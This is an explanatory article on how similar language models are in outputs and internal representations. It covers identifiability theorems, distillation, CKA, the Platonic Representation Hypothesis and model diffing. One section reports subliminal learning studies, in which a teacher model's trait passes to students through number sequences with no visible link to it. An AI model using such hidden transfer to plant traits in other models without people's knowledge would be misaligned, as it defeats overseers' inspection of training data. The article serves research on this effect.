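Word choice alone identifies an assistant most of the time. ChatGPT often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". The first word was enough to identify the assistant about 50 percent of the time. Formatting also helps, since Claude used bold text and headings less often than the others.

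The results for paraphrases and translations show that exact wording isn't the only cue to which assistant wrote an answer. A paraphrase keeps the order of the points, the examples and the amount of detail, and ChatGPT tended to explain at greater length than Claude. A summary removes most of these cues too, and the accuracy of identifying the assistant drops sharply but stays well above chance. So the assistants also differed somewhat in what they said. All five are older models, and nobody has shown that current assistants are equally easy to tell apart.

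### How both findings can be true

A similarity score averages over everything in two answers, while a classifier can base its decision on just the features that differ. Suppose two assistants always compare time to a river but differ in five independent habits of wording and layout. If each habit identifies the right assistant 80 percent of the time, a majority vote of the five is right 94 percent of the time, even though both assistants use the same metaphor.

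The measurements fit this account. In Sun and colleagues' data, a 0-to-1 score for shared words averaged 0.66 for two replies from the same assistant and 0.50 for replies from different assistants. Davey and colleagues found the same pattern for similarity in meaning, with scores of 0.857 for answers from the same model and 0.750 for answers from different models. Answers from different models can be more alike than answers from different people and still differ enough to identify which model wrote them.

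Models also differ in their less likely answers, though they often share the second most likely one. When the models in Parikh's census didn't answer "ketchup" to a request for a condiment, 91 percent of their answers were "mustard". Rarer answers revealed more about where a model came from. When models were compared only on answers other than the favorites, 56 of 93 were most similar to a model from their own family. About 43 would be expected from how often each model gives rare answers. Some models also had stable preferences of their own. Claude Fable 5 chose "gouda" as its cheese all eight times, while the usual answer was "cheddar".

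Asking for something unusual brings out some of these less likely answers, but the models can agree on those too. When Parikh asked an earlier group of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44 percent of the answers were "durian". Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the prompt, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. Across their 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48 percent of the classifiable answers, and the most effective rewordings reduced this to about 35 percent. The number of different ideas rose only slightly, and the increase could have been due to chance.

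## Does a different continuation mean a different internal representation?

Two models can encode a prompt in the same way and still continue it differently. The difference can arise in the last step of the computation, which turns a model's representation of the text into probabilities.

### The last step

In the softmax formula from the first section, rename the last layer's list of numbers for a text x as f(x), and the fixed list of weights that belongs to a token y as g(y), its token vector. The probability of y is then

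p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The dot product f(x) · g(y) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It can also include the constant b_i if every f(x) gets an extra entry equal to 1 and every g(y) gets its constant in the same position. Nearly all of the network computes f, while g is a table with one row per token.

Suppose that models A and B both represent "The bank was" as f(x) = (2, 1), but have different token vectors.

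| Next word | Token vector in A | Probability in A | Token vector in B | Probability in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | (0.69, 0) | 0.60 | (0.69, 0) | 0.20 |
| steep | (0, 0.51) | 0.25 | (0, 2.71) | 0.75 |
| robbed | (0, 0) | 0.15 | (0, 0) | 0.05 |

The probabilities are the same as before, and the models differ in only one number in one token vector. Under greedy choice, A still writes about a closed bank and B about a steep bank, although both encode the prompt identically. Temperature also changes the probabilities without changing f(x), because dividing every score by the temperature has the same effect as dividing every token vector by it.

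If two models' distributions differ, then the models must differ in f, which represents the prompt, or in g, which gives each token its vector, but the probabilities after a single prompt aren't enough to tell which. Separately trained models will hardly ever have exactly the same f, because training adjusts f and g together. But a developer could make two models with the same f and different g by retraining only the token vectors of a finished model.

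### When equal predictions force matching representations

Two models that give exactly the same probabilities after every text can still have different representations. If we double the first entry of every f(x) in model A and halve the first entry of every token vector, the representation of "The bank was" becomes (4, 1), but every score stays the same. More generally, an invertible linear map can rotate, stretch or skew all the representations together, and a matching change to the token vectors cancels its effect on the scores.

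Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under one condition, no other difference is possible. The proof is short. Pick a reference token y₀ and take the logarithm of the ratio between another token's probability and that of y₀. The two denominators cancel, which leaves

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

Two models with equal probabilities have equal log ratios. If f(x) has M entries, choose M tokens and make the differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a square matrix L. With primes for the second model and ᵀ for swapping rows and columns,

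Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x), so f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ

The same matrix A works for every text.

The condition, called diversity, ensures that L and A have inverses. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025), the differences between token vectors must cover M independent directions, and so must the differences between the representations of texts. Without this condition, the third entry of every token vector could be zero, and the model could then store anything in the third entry of f(x), such as the date of the text, without affecting any probability. The condition is easy to meet in practice because a model like GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but only roughly a thousand entries in f(x).

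The two models can have different architectures and any number of layers. If their predictions are equal, any property that a weighted sum can read from one model's last layer can also be read that way from the other's. But the theorem requires both models to have the same vocabulary and the same M, and it doesn't cover earlier layers.

### Why nearly equal predictions are not enough

Separately trained models almost never make exactly the same predictions. Even Pythia models that differ only in their seed are about 0.12 bits per byte apart. So it matters whether the theorem still holds approximately when two distributions are close but not identical.

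Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even when no linear map can align the models' last layers. Their construction is two-dimensional, so each text and each token can be drawn as an arrow on a page. The words in this version are invented.

In model C, the token vectors for "closed", "steep", "robbed" and "muddy" point east, north, west and south, and all have length ρ. Each text's arrow has length 1 and is closest in direction to the vector for its most likely next token. Model D is model C with the vectors for "robbed" and "muddy" swapped, and the arrows of the texts that lead to those words turned along with them. An arrow that was 20 degrees from "robbed" is still 20 degrees from it, but now points roughly south instead of west.

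No linear map can turn C's representations into D's, because a linear map always sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors. In C, the representation of a text that points straight at "closed" is opposite to the representation of one that points straight at "robbed", but in D these two representations are at right angles.

Now make the token vectors longer, and consider a text that lies 20 degrees from "robbed" in C, on the side of "steep".

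| Length ρ | Probability of "robbed" (both models) | Probability of "steep" in C | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.9992 | 0.0008 | 0.017 |
| 18 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | 0.0007 |

The predictions become almost identical, while the texts' arrows stay where they were. This is possible because KL divergence weights each log ratio by a probability. At length 12, C gives "steep" nearly five million times the probability that D gives it, but C's probability for the word is only 0.0008, so this ratio adds just 0.017 bits. The arrangement of the arrows, however, depends on the scores of all tokens, including those that both models are very unlikely to write.

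It also follows that two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have dissimilar representations, if each input in the data has only one correct answer. In ordinary text, an input such as "The bank was" has many good continuations. Still, as Nielsen and colleagues point out, often only a few next tokens are plausible, which leaves thousands of unlikely tokens whose scores can differ between the two models.

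### A distance that does limit the difference

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between distributions that does constrain representations. Like Oyama and colleagues' shortcut for KL divergence, it uses the variance of differences in log-probability, but it examines each token separately and takes the worst case. Let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, across texts, of the log ratio between token y and the reference token. The main term is

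t₁ = max_y √Var_x [ log p(y | x) / ψ(y) − log p′(y | x) / ψ′(y) ]

It includes the same comparison for the reference token, and a second term, t₂, swaps the roles of texts and tokens. The distance is the larger of t₁ and t₂, apart from two extra terms with a tiny weight that make it a distance in the strict mathematical sense. Rare and common tokens count equally.

If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the two representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for a representation with M = 2 entries and 0.000125 for one with M = 4,000, so real language models are far from meeting this condition.

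When the team simulated their construction with longer and longer token vectors, the new distance stayed high while the KL divergence fell toward zero. The last column gives the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map turns one set of representations into the other and 0 when they have no linear relation.

| Length ρ | KL divergence | New distance | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
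| 3 | 0.8866 | 1.3176 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 1.3171 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 1.3172 | 0.0010 |

Something similar happens in trained networks. The team trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, and limited the representation to two entries. Pictures of the same kind formed clusters, and trucks were always next to automobiles. In one training run the trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two networks had nearly equal losses on new pictures (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

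This result supports the theory only indirectly. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which isn't small, so the result shows that equally good models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly equal predictions can. The representations also had only two dimensions, and ten clusters arranged in a ring have just two neighbors each, in a partly arbitrary order. A language model's last layer has room for many more neighbors, which may make such reordering less common.

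In another experiment, the team trained small networks to label points on a plane, with 20 random seeds for each of five widths. Wider networks made more similar predictions, as measured by the new distance, and had more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues had also found, in networks trained on images, that representations became more linearly related as networks and datasets grew. So larger models may tend to learn similar representations, even though no theorem guarantees it.

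### Can a copy of the predictions lose a concept?

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced this distance with a simpler one, the typical size of the difference between two models' scores. They call it the logit distance, and they proved that a small one guarantees similar representations. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if both models give every token at least some probability τ, and then only through

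(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. This makes the bound useless in practice, and the team showed that a much better one isn't possible.

The difference matters when distilling a teacher model into a student. The team trained teachers on artificial pictures of birds to recognize the species and an attribute such as crest color. They then trained students on the teachers' species predictions alone, and tested whether a weighted sum of the entries in the students' last layer could still identify the attribute.

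| Model | Species correct | Attribute correct | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on differences in scores | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

Guessing would identify the attribute correctly 3 percent of the time. The student trained on KL divergence recognized species as well as its teacher, but a weighted sum could recover almost nothing about the attribute from its last layer. However, the students trained on scores also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the experiment doesn't compare students whose predictions are equally close to the teacher's. It does show that models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in what their last layers encode. The team hasn't yet run the experiment on language models.

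### Traits that pass mainly between related models

Another kind of evidence comes from training two models on the same text and comparing the effects. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those sequences. The student began to favor the same animal. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model.

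In the same paper, researchers also prompted Qwen2.5 7B to love cats and had it write a million number sequences. They then trained a copy of Qwen and a Llama 3.1 8B model on those sequences, using the same settings. After training, the Qwen copy named the cat as its favorite animal in 57 to 80 percent of answers, and Llama did in a few percent. Llama hadn't named it once in 1,000 answers before training. So making the same numbers more likely also made "cat" much more likely in Qwen, but only slightly more likely in Llama.

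The softmax formula suggests how this could happen. Suppose the teacher's preference amounts to adding a fixed list of numbers, v, to every f(x). This raises the score of "cat" by v · g(cat), but it also changes the score of every number token. A student with the same token vectors can reproduce the altered number frequencies by adding v too, which also raises the score of "cat". A student with different token vectors may need a different list to reproduce those frequencies, and that list might not favor "cat". This is a simplification, because training changes every layer, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation. It reports that adding such a list to a model's activations reliably helps it predict text that the same model wrote with the trait, but helps less reliably with another model's text.

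### Which part of a shared origin matters?

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tests this with small base models, varying what the teacher and student have in common. The researchers trained a teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, had it write number sequences, and trained a student on 10,000 of those sequences. They trained control students on numbers written by a model without the preference. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The released Pythia copies should have differed only in their starting weights, but they turned out to have the same ones, so the team trained two new copies.

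| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia, 160 million weights** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo, 1 billion weights** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
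| Different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Larger differences** | | |
| Different size (Pythia, 160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every condition. In Pythia pairs that shared only their design and corpus, 5,010 runs succeeded, while chance alone would produce more than 586 successes only 5 percent of the time. So transfer doesn't require a shared origin, contrary to what the earlier results suggested, but a shared origin makes it much stronger. The median rise was about 44 times as large between copies of the same Pythia model as between Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order. These medians exclude unsuccessful runs, so they understate the gap.

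In Pythia, the starting weights affected internal representations more than the order of the data did. Suzuki and colleagues found that order had the stronger effect on how often models used particular words, so two models that write alike may not have the most similar internal representations. This pattern may not hold for other models, since in OLMo, pairs that shared a corpus did slightly better than pairs that shared starting weights.

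The advantage of a shared origin disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full next-token distributions instead of from numbers. The students wrote their own text, without animal names, and training moved their probabilities at each position towards the teacher's. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of them a teacher from a different model had more effect than one made from the student's own base model.

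Much of this transfer can happen without a hidden connection, because the distributions include the probabilities of the animals' names. When the team used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and removed animal names, transfer fell sharply. Almost none remained from the smaller to the larger of two Pythia models, but some remained when teacher and student came from the same model. This fits the view that models share a vocabulary more than the internal links between unrelated tokens.

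Even so, the amount of transfer is a poor measure of how similar two models are, because it often depends on which one is the teacher. The smallest Pythia in these experiments passed the bear preference on to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion weights, but picked up little from any of them. Models also become able to pass on traits and to acquire them at different points in training, so weak transfer may only mean that the student is bad at acquiring traits.

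### What outputs alone can establish

In the proof of the theorem, the log probability ratios for M suitable tokens equal Lᵀ f(x), which is the last-layer representation up to an invertible linear map. Anyone with exact probabilities for enough tokens could therefore compare two models' last layers without seeing their activations.

In the invented example, if A and B share f for every text, then for every prompt B's log ratio between "steep" and "robbed" is 5.3 times A's, and their log ratios between "closed" and "robbed" are equal. If this held for thousands of prompts, the models would differ only in their token vectors. If no fixed weighted sums of A's log ratios gave B's, no linear map would turn A's representations of texts into B's.

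Samples of text are far less informative. At length 12, model D gives "steep" a probability of about 2 in 10 billion after the example text, so the word would practically never appear in a sample, yet its score helps determine how D arranges texts. Samples can be used to estimate the probabilities of common tokens, but very different last layers can produce those same probabilities. Differences across many samples can therefore show that two distributions differ, but not whether f or g is responsible. Similarities across many samples give some reason to expect similar representations, given how larger networks behaved in these experiments, but don't prove it.

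Outputs reveal even less about the steps that lead to the last layer. Two models can reach the same answer by different methods, as Chan and colleagues' models did. This difference may show up only in earlier layers, and researchers have to record the activations in those layers to compare them.

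## Are the representations of different models alike?

When two models are trained separately, the first number in one model's activations has no fixed relation to the first number in the other's, and one may have more numbers than the other. To compare layers, researchers therefore give both models the same texts and check which texts get similar activations in each model. For example, if "the bank was closed" gets activations similar to those for "the shop was shut" and very different from those for "the bank was steep" in both models, then the models represent the relations among these three texts alike, even if the individual numbers differ.

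### Two measures of likeness

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the similarity of every pair of texts. Let f(x_i) be one model's activations for text i at some layer, after subtracting their average over all the texts. The table K holds the dot products K_ij = f(x_i) · f(x_j), and L holds the same products for the other model. Then

CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² × Σ_ij L_ij²)

The score is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other, and 0 when the two sets of activations are not linearly related.

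The invented models C and D from the previous section can be compared on four texts, one pointing straight at each of the words "closed", "steep", "robbed" and "muddy". In both models, each text has a similarity of 1 with itself, −1 with the text opposite it and 0 with the other two. But "closed" is opposite "robbed" in C and "muddy" in D, so only the four 1s are nonzero in both tables. The top of the fraction is 4, each sum of squares is 8, and CKA is 0.5.

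Nearest-neighbor overlap is simpler. For each text i, list the k texts with the most similar activations in one model (N_i) and in the other (N′_i), and compute

overlap = average over i of |N_i ∩ N′_i| / k

If the models have 4 of 10 neighbors in common for a typical text, the overlap is 0.4.

Each measure leaves something out. Overlap doesn't measure how close the neighbors are, their order, or how the model arranges everything further away. CKA covers all pairs, but it depends mainly on the directions in which activations vary most. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested this on BERT, an early language model. CKA registered more difference than a change of seed produces only after almost all of a layer's components were deleted, starting with the least important. A concept that a model encodes in a direction with little variance could therefore disappear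 with little effect on the score.

CKA can also be low for models that make identical predictions. Rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change CKA, but stretching them as described in the previous section can lower it, even when the stretch doesn't affect any prediction. Suppose a model's last layer has 100 entries that vary equally and independently, and in a copy of the model the first entry is multiplied by 100. CKA between the two is about 0.10.

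Real models have something like this stretched entry. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations in Qwen2.5 1.5B reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. In the middle layers of models with such outliers, one or two directions hold most of the variance. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) computed CKA for every pair of 23 models. The lowest score, 0.106, was for Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, two sizes of one family. Outliers might explain this odd result.

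### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about these comparisons is that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, texts and pictures are the shadows, and a good enough model of either would recover the same world behind them.

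"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compares 78 vision models. Those that did well on many tasks represented pictures in similar ways, while the weak ones differed more from each other. The paper then compares language models with vision models, using Wikipedia captions for the former and the matching pictures for the latter. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures the vision model represented as similar. This happened even with vision models that had never learned from text.

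With k set to 10, the overlap reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbors in ten. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbors in ten, a score of 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether it counts as strong. They chose this measure after finding only a weak trend with CKA, and argued that the exact similarity a model assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

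They suggest that representations converge because fewer of them work for many tasks than for a few, and predicting text from the whole web involves a great many tasks. Larger models should also be better at finding the best solution, if there is one. A large model could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training seems to favor simple ones, which would narrow the choice further.

For an idealized world, they also have a mathematical argument. Suppose a model learns to judge whether two observations a and b occur close together. With enough data and a suitable design, its representations satisfy

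f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing the two together. If a river and a bank appear together eight times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is 2.08. Now suppose every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. The pictures then occur together as often as the descriptions do, so a model of either kind arrives at the same table of dot products, and CKA between them is 1.

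Real pictures and texts don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues themselves give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture conveys. The argument is also about models that learn which observations occur together, whereas chat models learn to predict the next token. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection, that measures based on correlation can't establish what a representation is about. Two models could score just as high because both track the same accidental regularity in their data.

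### How much of the score is chance?

In the example of models C and D, the CKA of 0.5 is the lowest score that any shuffle of D's four texts can produce, so it isn't a sign of moderate agreement. There are three ways to pair four texts as opposites, so a third of random shuffles restore C's pairing and score 1. The rest score 0.5, which makes the average 0.67.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that comparisons of real models can give unrelated representations high CKA scores when the activations are long lists of numbers and the texts are few. For unrelated activations that vary equally and independently in d directions, the expected score with n texts is roughly d / (n + d), which is 0.80 for 4,096 directions and 1,024 texts. Real activations vary less evenly, so their expected score is lower, but it still rises with the width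 of the model. Depth can also inflate the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A deeper model has more chances to produce a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by repeatedly shuffling the order of one model's texts, using the same shuffle for all its layers. After each shuffle, they recompute whatever score the study reports, including the search for the best match. They find the threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), where s is the real score, or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25.

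They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, following the original experiment. Before calibration, the CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability, and afterwards at only 0.45. For nearest-neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. As the language models' ability increased, their representations became more like the vision models' in which items were neighbors, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that representations converge on which items are near each other. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, but two models can have the same neighbors without arranging the whole set alike.

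Even the weaker claim depends on how many items a study includes. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that among 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbors are the nearest 1 percent, so two models can match by agreeing only roughly, for example by placing a picture of a car near any other car. With millions of items, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million items, overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlap stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1 percent of items instead of a fixed number. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer follow the original trend towards closer agreement with vision models when capability is measured by tests of knowledge and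 reasoning.

These objections mostly concern comparisons between language models and vision models. Language models' representations are much more like each other. In the larger collections, pairs of models that both took text, or both took pictures, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models detailed captions of pictures from the same category, such as one breed of dog, and the models' similarity rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. This is strong evidence that language models share fine structure, at least for descriptions of objects.

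The agreement also depends on the layer, and a layer can be more like its counterpart in another model than like a later layer in its own. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) gives an example in which a layer of Llama 3.1 8B and a corresponding layer of Gemma 2 9B shared six of their ten nearest neighbors for one text, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none.

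### Why language models might share neighborhoods

In October 2026, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues proposed a theory of this pattern in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. They assumed that text has a hidden hierarchy, with meaning at the top and particular words at the bottom, and built pairs of artificial languages with this structure. Each sentence starts as a single hidden symbol, which expands into two symbols, then four, and so on down to the visible tokens. The two languages in each pair have the same rules at the upper levels but different rules and vocabularies at the lower ones, much as an English sentence and its Polish translation express the same content in different words.

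The best possible predictor for such a language is known exactly. It works up from the visible tokens, estimating the probability of each hidden symbol, and then works back down to predict the next token. If a network's layers carry out these steps in order, the early layers represent one language's words, the middle layers represent the upper symbols that the languages share, and the late layers represent words again. A sentence and its translation should therefore have the most similar neighbors in the middle layers.

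Trained transformers matched this prediction. Even two networks trained separately, one on each language, had similar representations, although the languages had no tokens in common. The similarity was weak with little training text and grew with more, which fits the theory because networks learn the lower levels first and the shared ones later.

In real language models, much of each layer's activations carries over from the layer before, including details about particular words. The theory also predicts that removing the part that is linearly predictable from the previous layer should leave the newly computed, more abstract part, and so make the representations of a sentence and its translation more alike. This prediction held across most layers of Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, on English sentences paired with Polish or Romanian translations. However, this test compares two languages inside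 one model. The evidence for separate models comes from small networks trained on artificial languages whose hierarchy the researchers designed.

Representations can also place the same texts near each other without sharing coordinates. Within a single network, Doshi and colleagues trained a simple readout to recover a hidden symbol from activations for one language, then applied it to the other. It failed unless the training text had included sentences that mixed the two languages. Separate models can likewise arrange texts in similar ways even though a readout made for one doesn't work on the other without a translation step.

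### Architecture, training text and untrained models

Models could also be alike because they have the same design. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, August 2026) compared four small models from different companies. Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral process text from left to right, while the encoder of Google's FLAN-T5 also uses the words that come after each position. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 among the three left-to-right models, but at most 0.11 between them and FLAN-T5. By this measure, architecture predicted similarity better than the company or its training data did.

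Nearest-neighbor overlap didn't confirm a difference between FLAN-T5 and the left-to-right models. The overlap was 0.19 to 0.43 among the left-to-right models and 0.10 to 0.40 with FLAN-T5, so the ranges largely coincide. FLAN-T5 also learned from a different training task, so a comparison with only one such model can't isolate the effect of architecture.

Training text affects a model's representations even when the design is the same. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares models trained on English children's stories with models trained on computer code, using five seeds for each corpus. CKA between seeds averaged 0.90 for the stories and 0.71 for Python. From the fifth block of layers on, CKA was 0.39 lower between story and code models than among story models. CKA between seeds was also high for raw binary code, at 0.86, but those models' activations varied in only about three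 effective directions, so models can agree closely because they encode very little.

A harder problem for the Platonic hypothesis is that untrained models, with random weights, can score higher than trained ones. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. They conclude that much of the likeness comes from architecture and that training drives models apart. Other results are mixed:

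- In Cárdenas Piepereit's comparison of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, CKA was about 0.81 before training and 0.01 after. But neighbor overlap was higher after training (0.18 to 0.30, against 0.05 to 0.06), the opposite of what Usama and Chang found for that measure (0.435 after, against 0.592 before).
- In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, CKA between untrained models was 0.67, well below the 0.90 for models trained on stories.

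An untrained network processes each text with random weights, so texts that share words or have similar lengths tend to get similar activations, whatever those weights are. Two untrained networks can therefore have a high CKA score because of the texts alone. Training replaces this arrangement of activations with one that may be less similar across models but carry more information. So a high CKA score doesn't require learning, but this doesn't mean that the similarity between trained models was there before training.

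### Alike in reading, different in answering?

Usama and Chang mainly asked whether models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 800 problems to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and later to two with about 70 billion. There were 200 problems each on school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday common sense. Usama and Chang recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

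| Comparison | CKA | Neighbor overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 | – |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 | – |
| Problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Problems that at least 10 of 14 models solved | 0.830 | 0.584 |

The "decision" is the first layer at which a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, predicts better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The models represent the problems similarly before that layer but much less so after it, and similarity drops by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. Usama and Chang take this as evidence that models encode a problem in similar ways but differ in how they answer it.

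Some drop in similarity would be expected even if two models answered in the same way. The last layers of each model use its own token vectors to score its own vocabulary, and CKA changes when a model stretches its activations to suit those vectors. Doshi and colleagues' theory also predicts less similarity near the output, because the computation returns from shared content to particular words. So the CKA of 0.274 shows that late representations differ, but the models may still reason in the same way. The same study also reports a CKA of 0.917 for "deep" layers, which seems hard to reconcile with 0.274. The two analyses must cover different layers or combine them differently.

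Surprisingly, the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on easier ones. If models converge because they capture reality, they should be most alike on problems they get right. Similarity was also higher on the hard problems when the team added the two larger models (0.901 against 0.839) and in four base models (0.962 against 0.827). Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the prompt on hard problems, which would reduce the differences between the models. In the six models they checked, attention was more spread out on harder problems, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. They didn't test whether changing the attention would change how alike the models were.

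The pattern reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang explain this by arguing that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, while other subjects allow many. They proposed this after seeing the result and say it needs a separate test, for example on formal logic. The gap for common sense was negligible (0.007), so only two of the four subjects show the pattern clearly. The gap averages only 0.02 across the four subjects, compared with 0.067 when all the problems are pooled, so the mix of subjects among the hard and easy problems may account for part of the pooled gap.

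The hard group has only 201 problems and the easy group 224, so by Gröger and colleagues' reasoning, chance could raise both scores considerably. The difference in size is too small to explain the gap between the scores, though, and the gap also appears in neighbor overlap, which has a much lower chance baseline.

Usama and Chang's evidence is weakest on whether models use the information they share. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66 percent of the time, about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9 percent). Deleting the directions the probe relied on changed 1.5 percent of answers in a test limited to the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5 percent in a broader test on 224 problems. Usama and Chang infer that the models share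 information about correctness but hardly use it. But a probe that barely beats guessing has found little of that information, so deleting what it found is weak evidence about whether the models use the rest.

Cárdenas Piepereit tested this more directly by training a small network to translate one model's activations into another's. For the three pairs of left-to-right models, the network picked out the matching question from 20 candidates 45 to 50 percent of the time, against 5 percent by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted a translated activation into the receiving model while it continued the bare prompt "Answer:", and checked whether the resulting text matched the original question. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, this worked in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the activation came from a different question. With Mistral as the receiver, it never worked, although the translation had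 been just as accurate. The test is small and the method may have failed for technical reasons, but here the models encoded questions in clearly similar ways, and the inserted activations still mostly didn't produce matching text.

Across many models, though, encoding and behavior are related. Potter and colleagues had their 23 models play games and write together in pairs. In one game, a model gives a one-word hint and its partner guesses the secret word. The pairs with the most similar encodings made about 66 percent more correct guesses than the least similar pairs. In joint writing tasks, the more similar pairs produced fewer distinct ideas. These associations remained after the team controlled for model family, tokenizer and difference in size, and they were strongest for the first third of the layers. The team could not measure shared training text, which could still cause the similarities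 in both encoding and behavior.

Current evidence suggests that language models with similar designs and training text represent a prompt in broadly similar ways. The similarity is clearest in which texts have representations close together. It makes similar behavior more likely, but it doesn't reliably extend to the layers that produce the answer. No experiment has yet determined whether differences in those layers come from different methods of computing the answer or from different vocabularies and scaling.

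## Can we find concepts that one model has and another lacks?

A score such as CKA measures how similar two models' representations are, but it doesn't identify what they represent differently. Model diffing is an attempt to list these differences one by one. It is named after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines changed between two versions of a program.

### One list of features for two models

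The method assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed list of numbers that the network adds to them when the concept is present. Only a few concepts are present at any point in a text, so a network can use many more directions than there are numbers in each activation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to recover these directions. It learns a long list of them, called "features", and describes each activation as the sum of a few.

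A crosscoder does this for two models at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work. Researchers run the same text through both models, record the activations at one layer of each, and train the crosscoder to reconstruct both:

h_A(x) ≈ Σ_i s_i(x) · u_i

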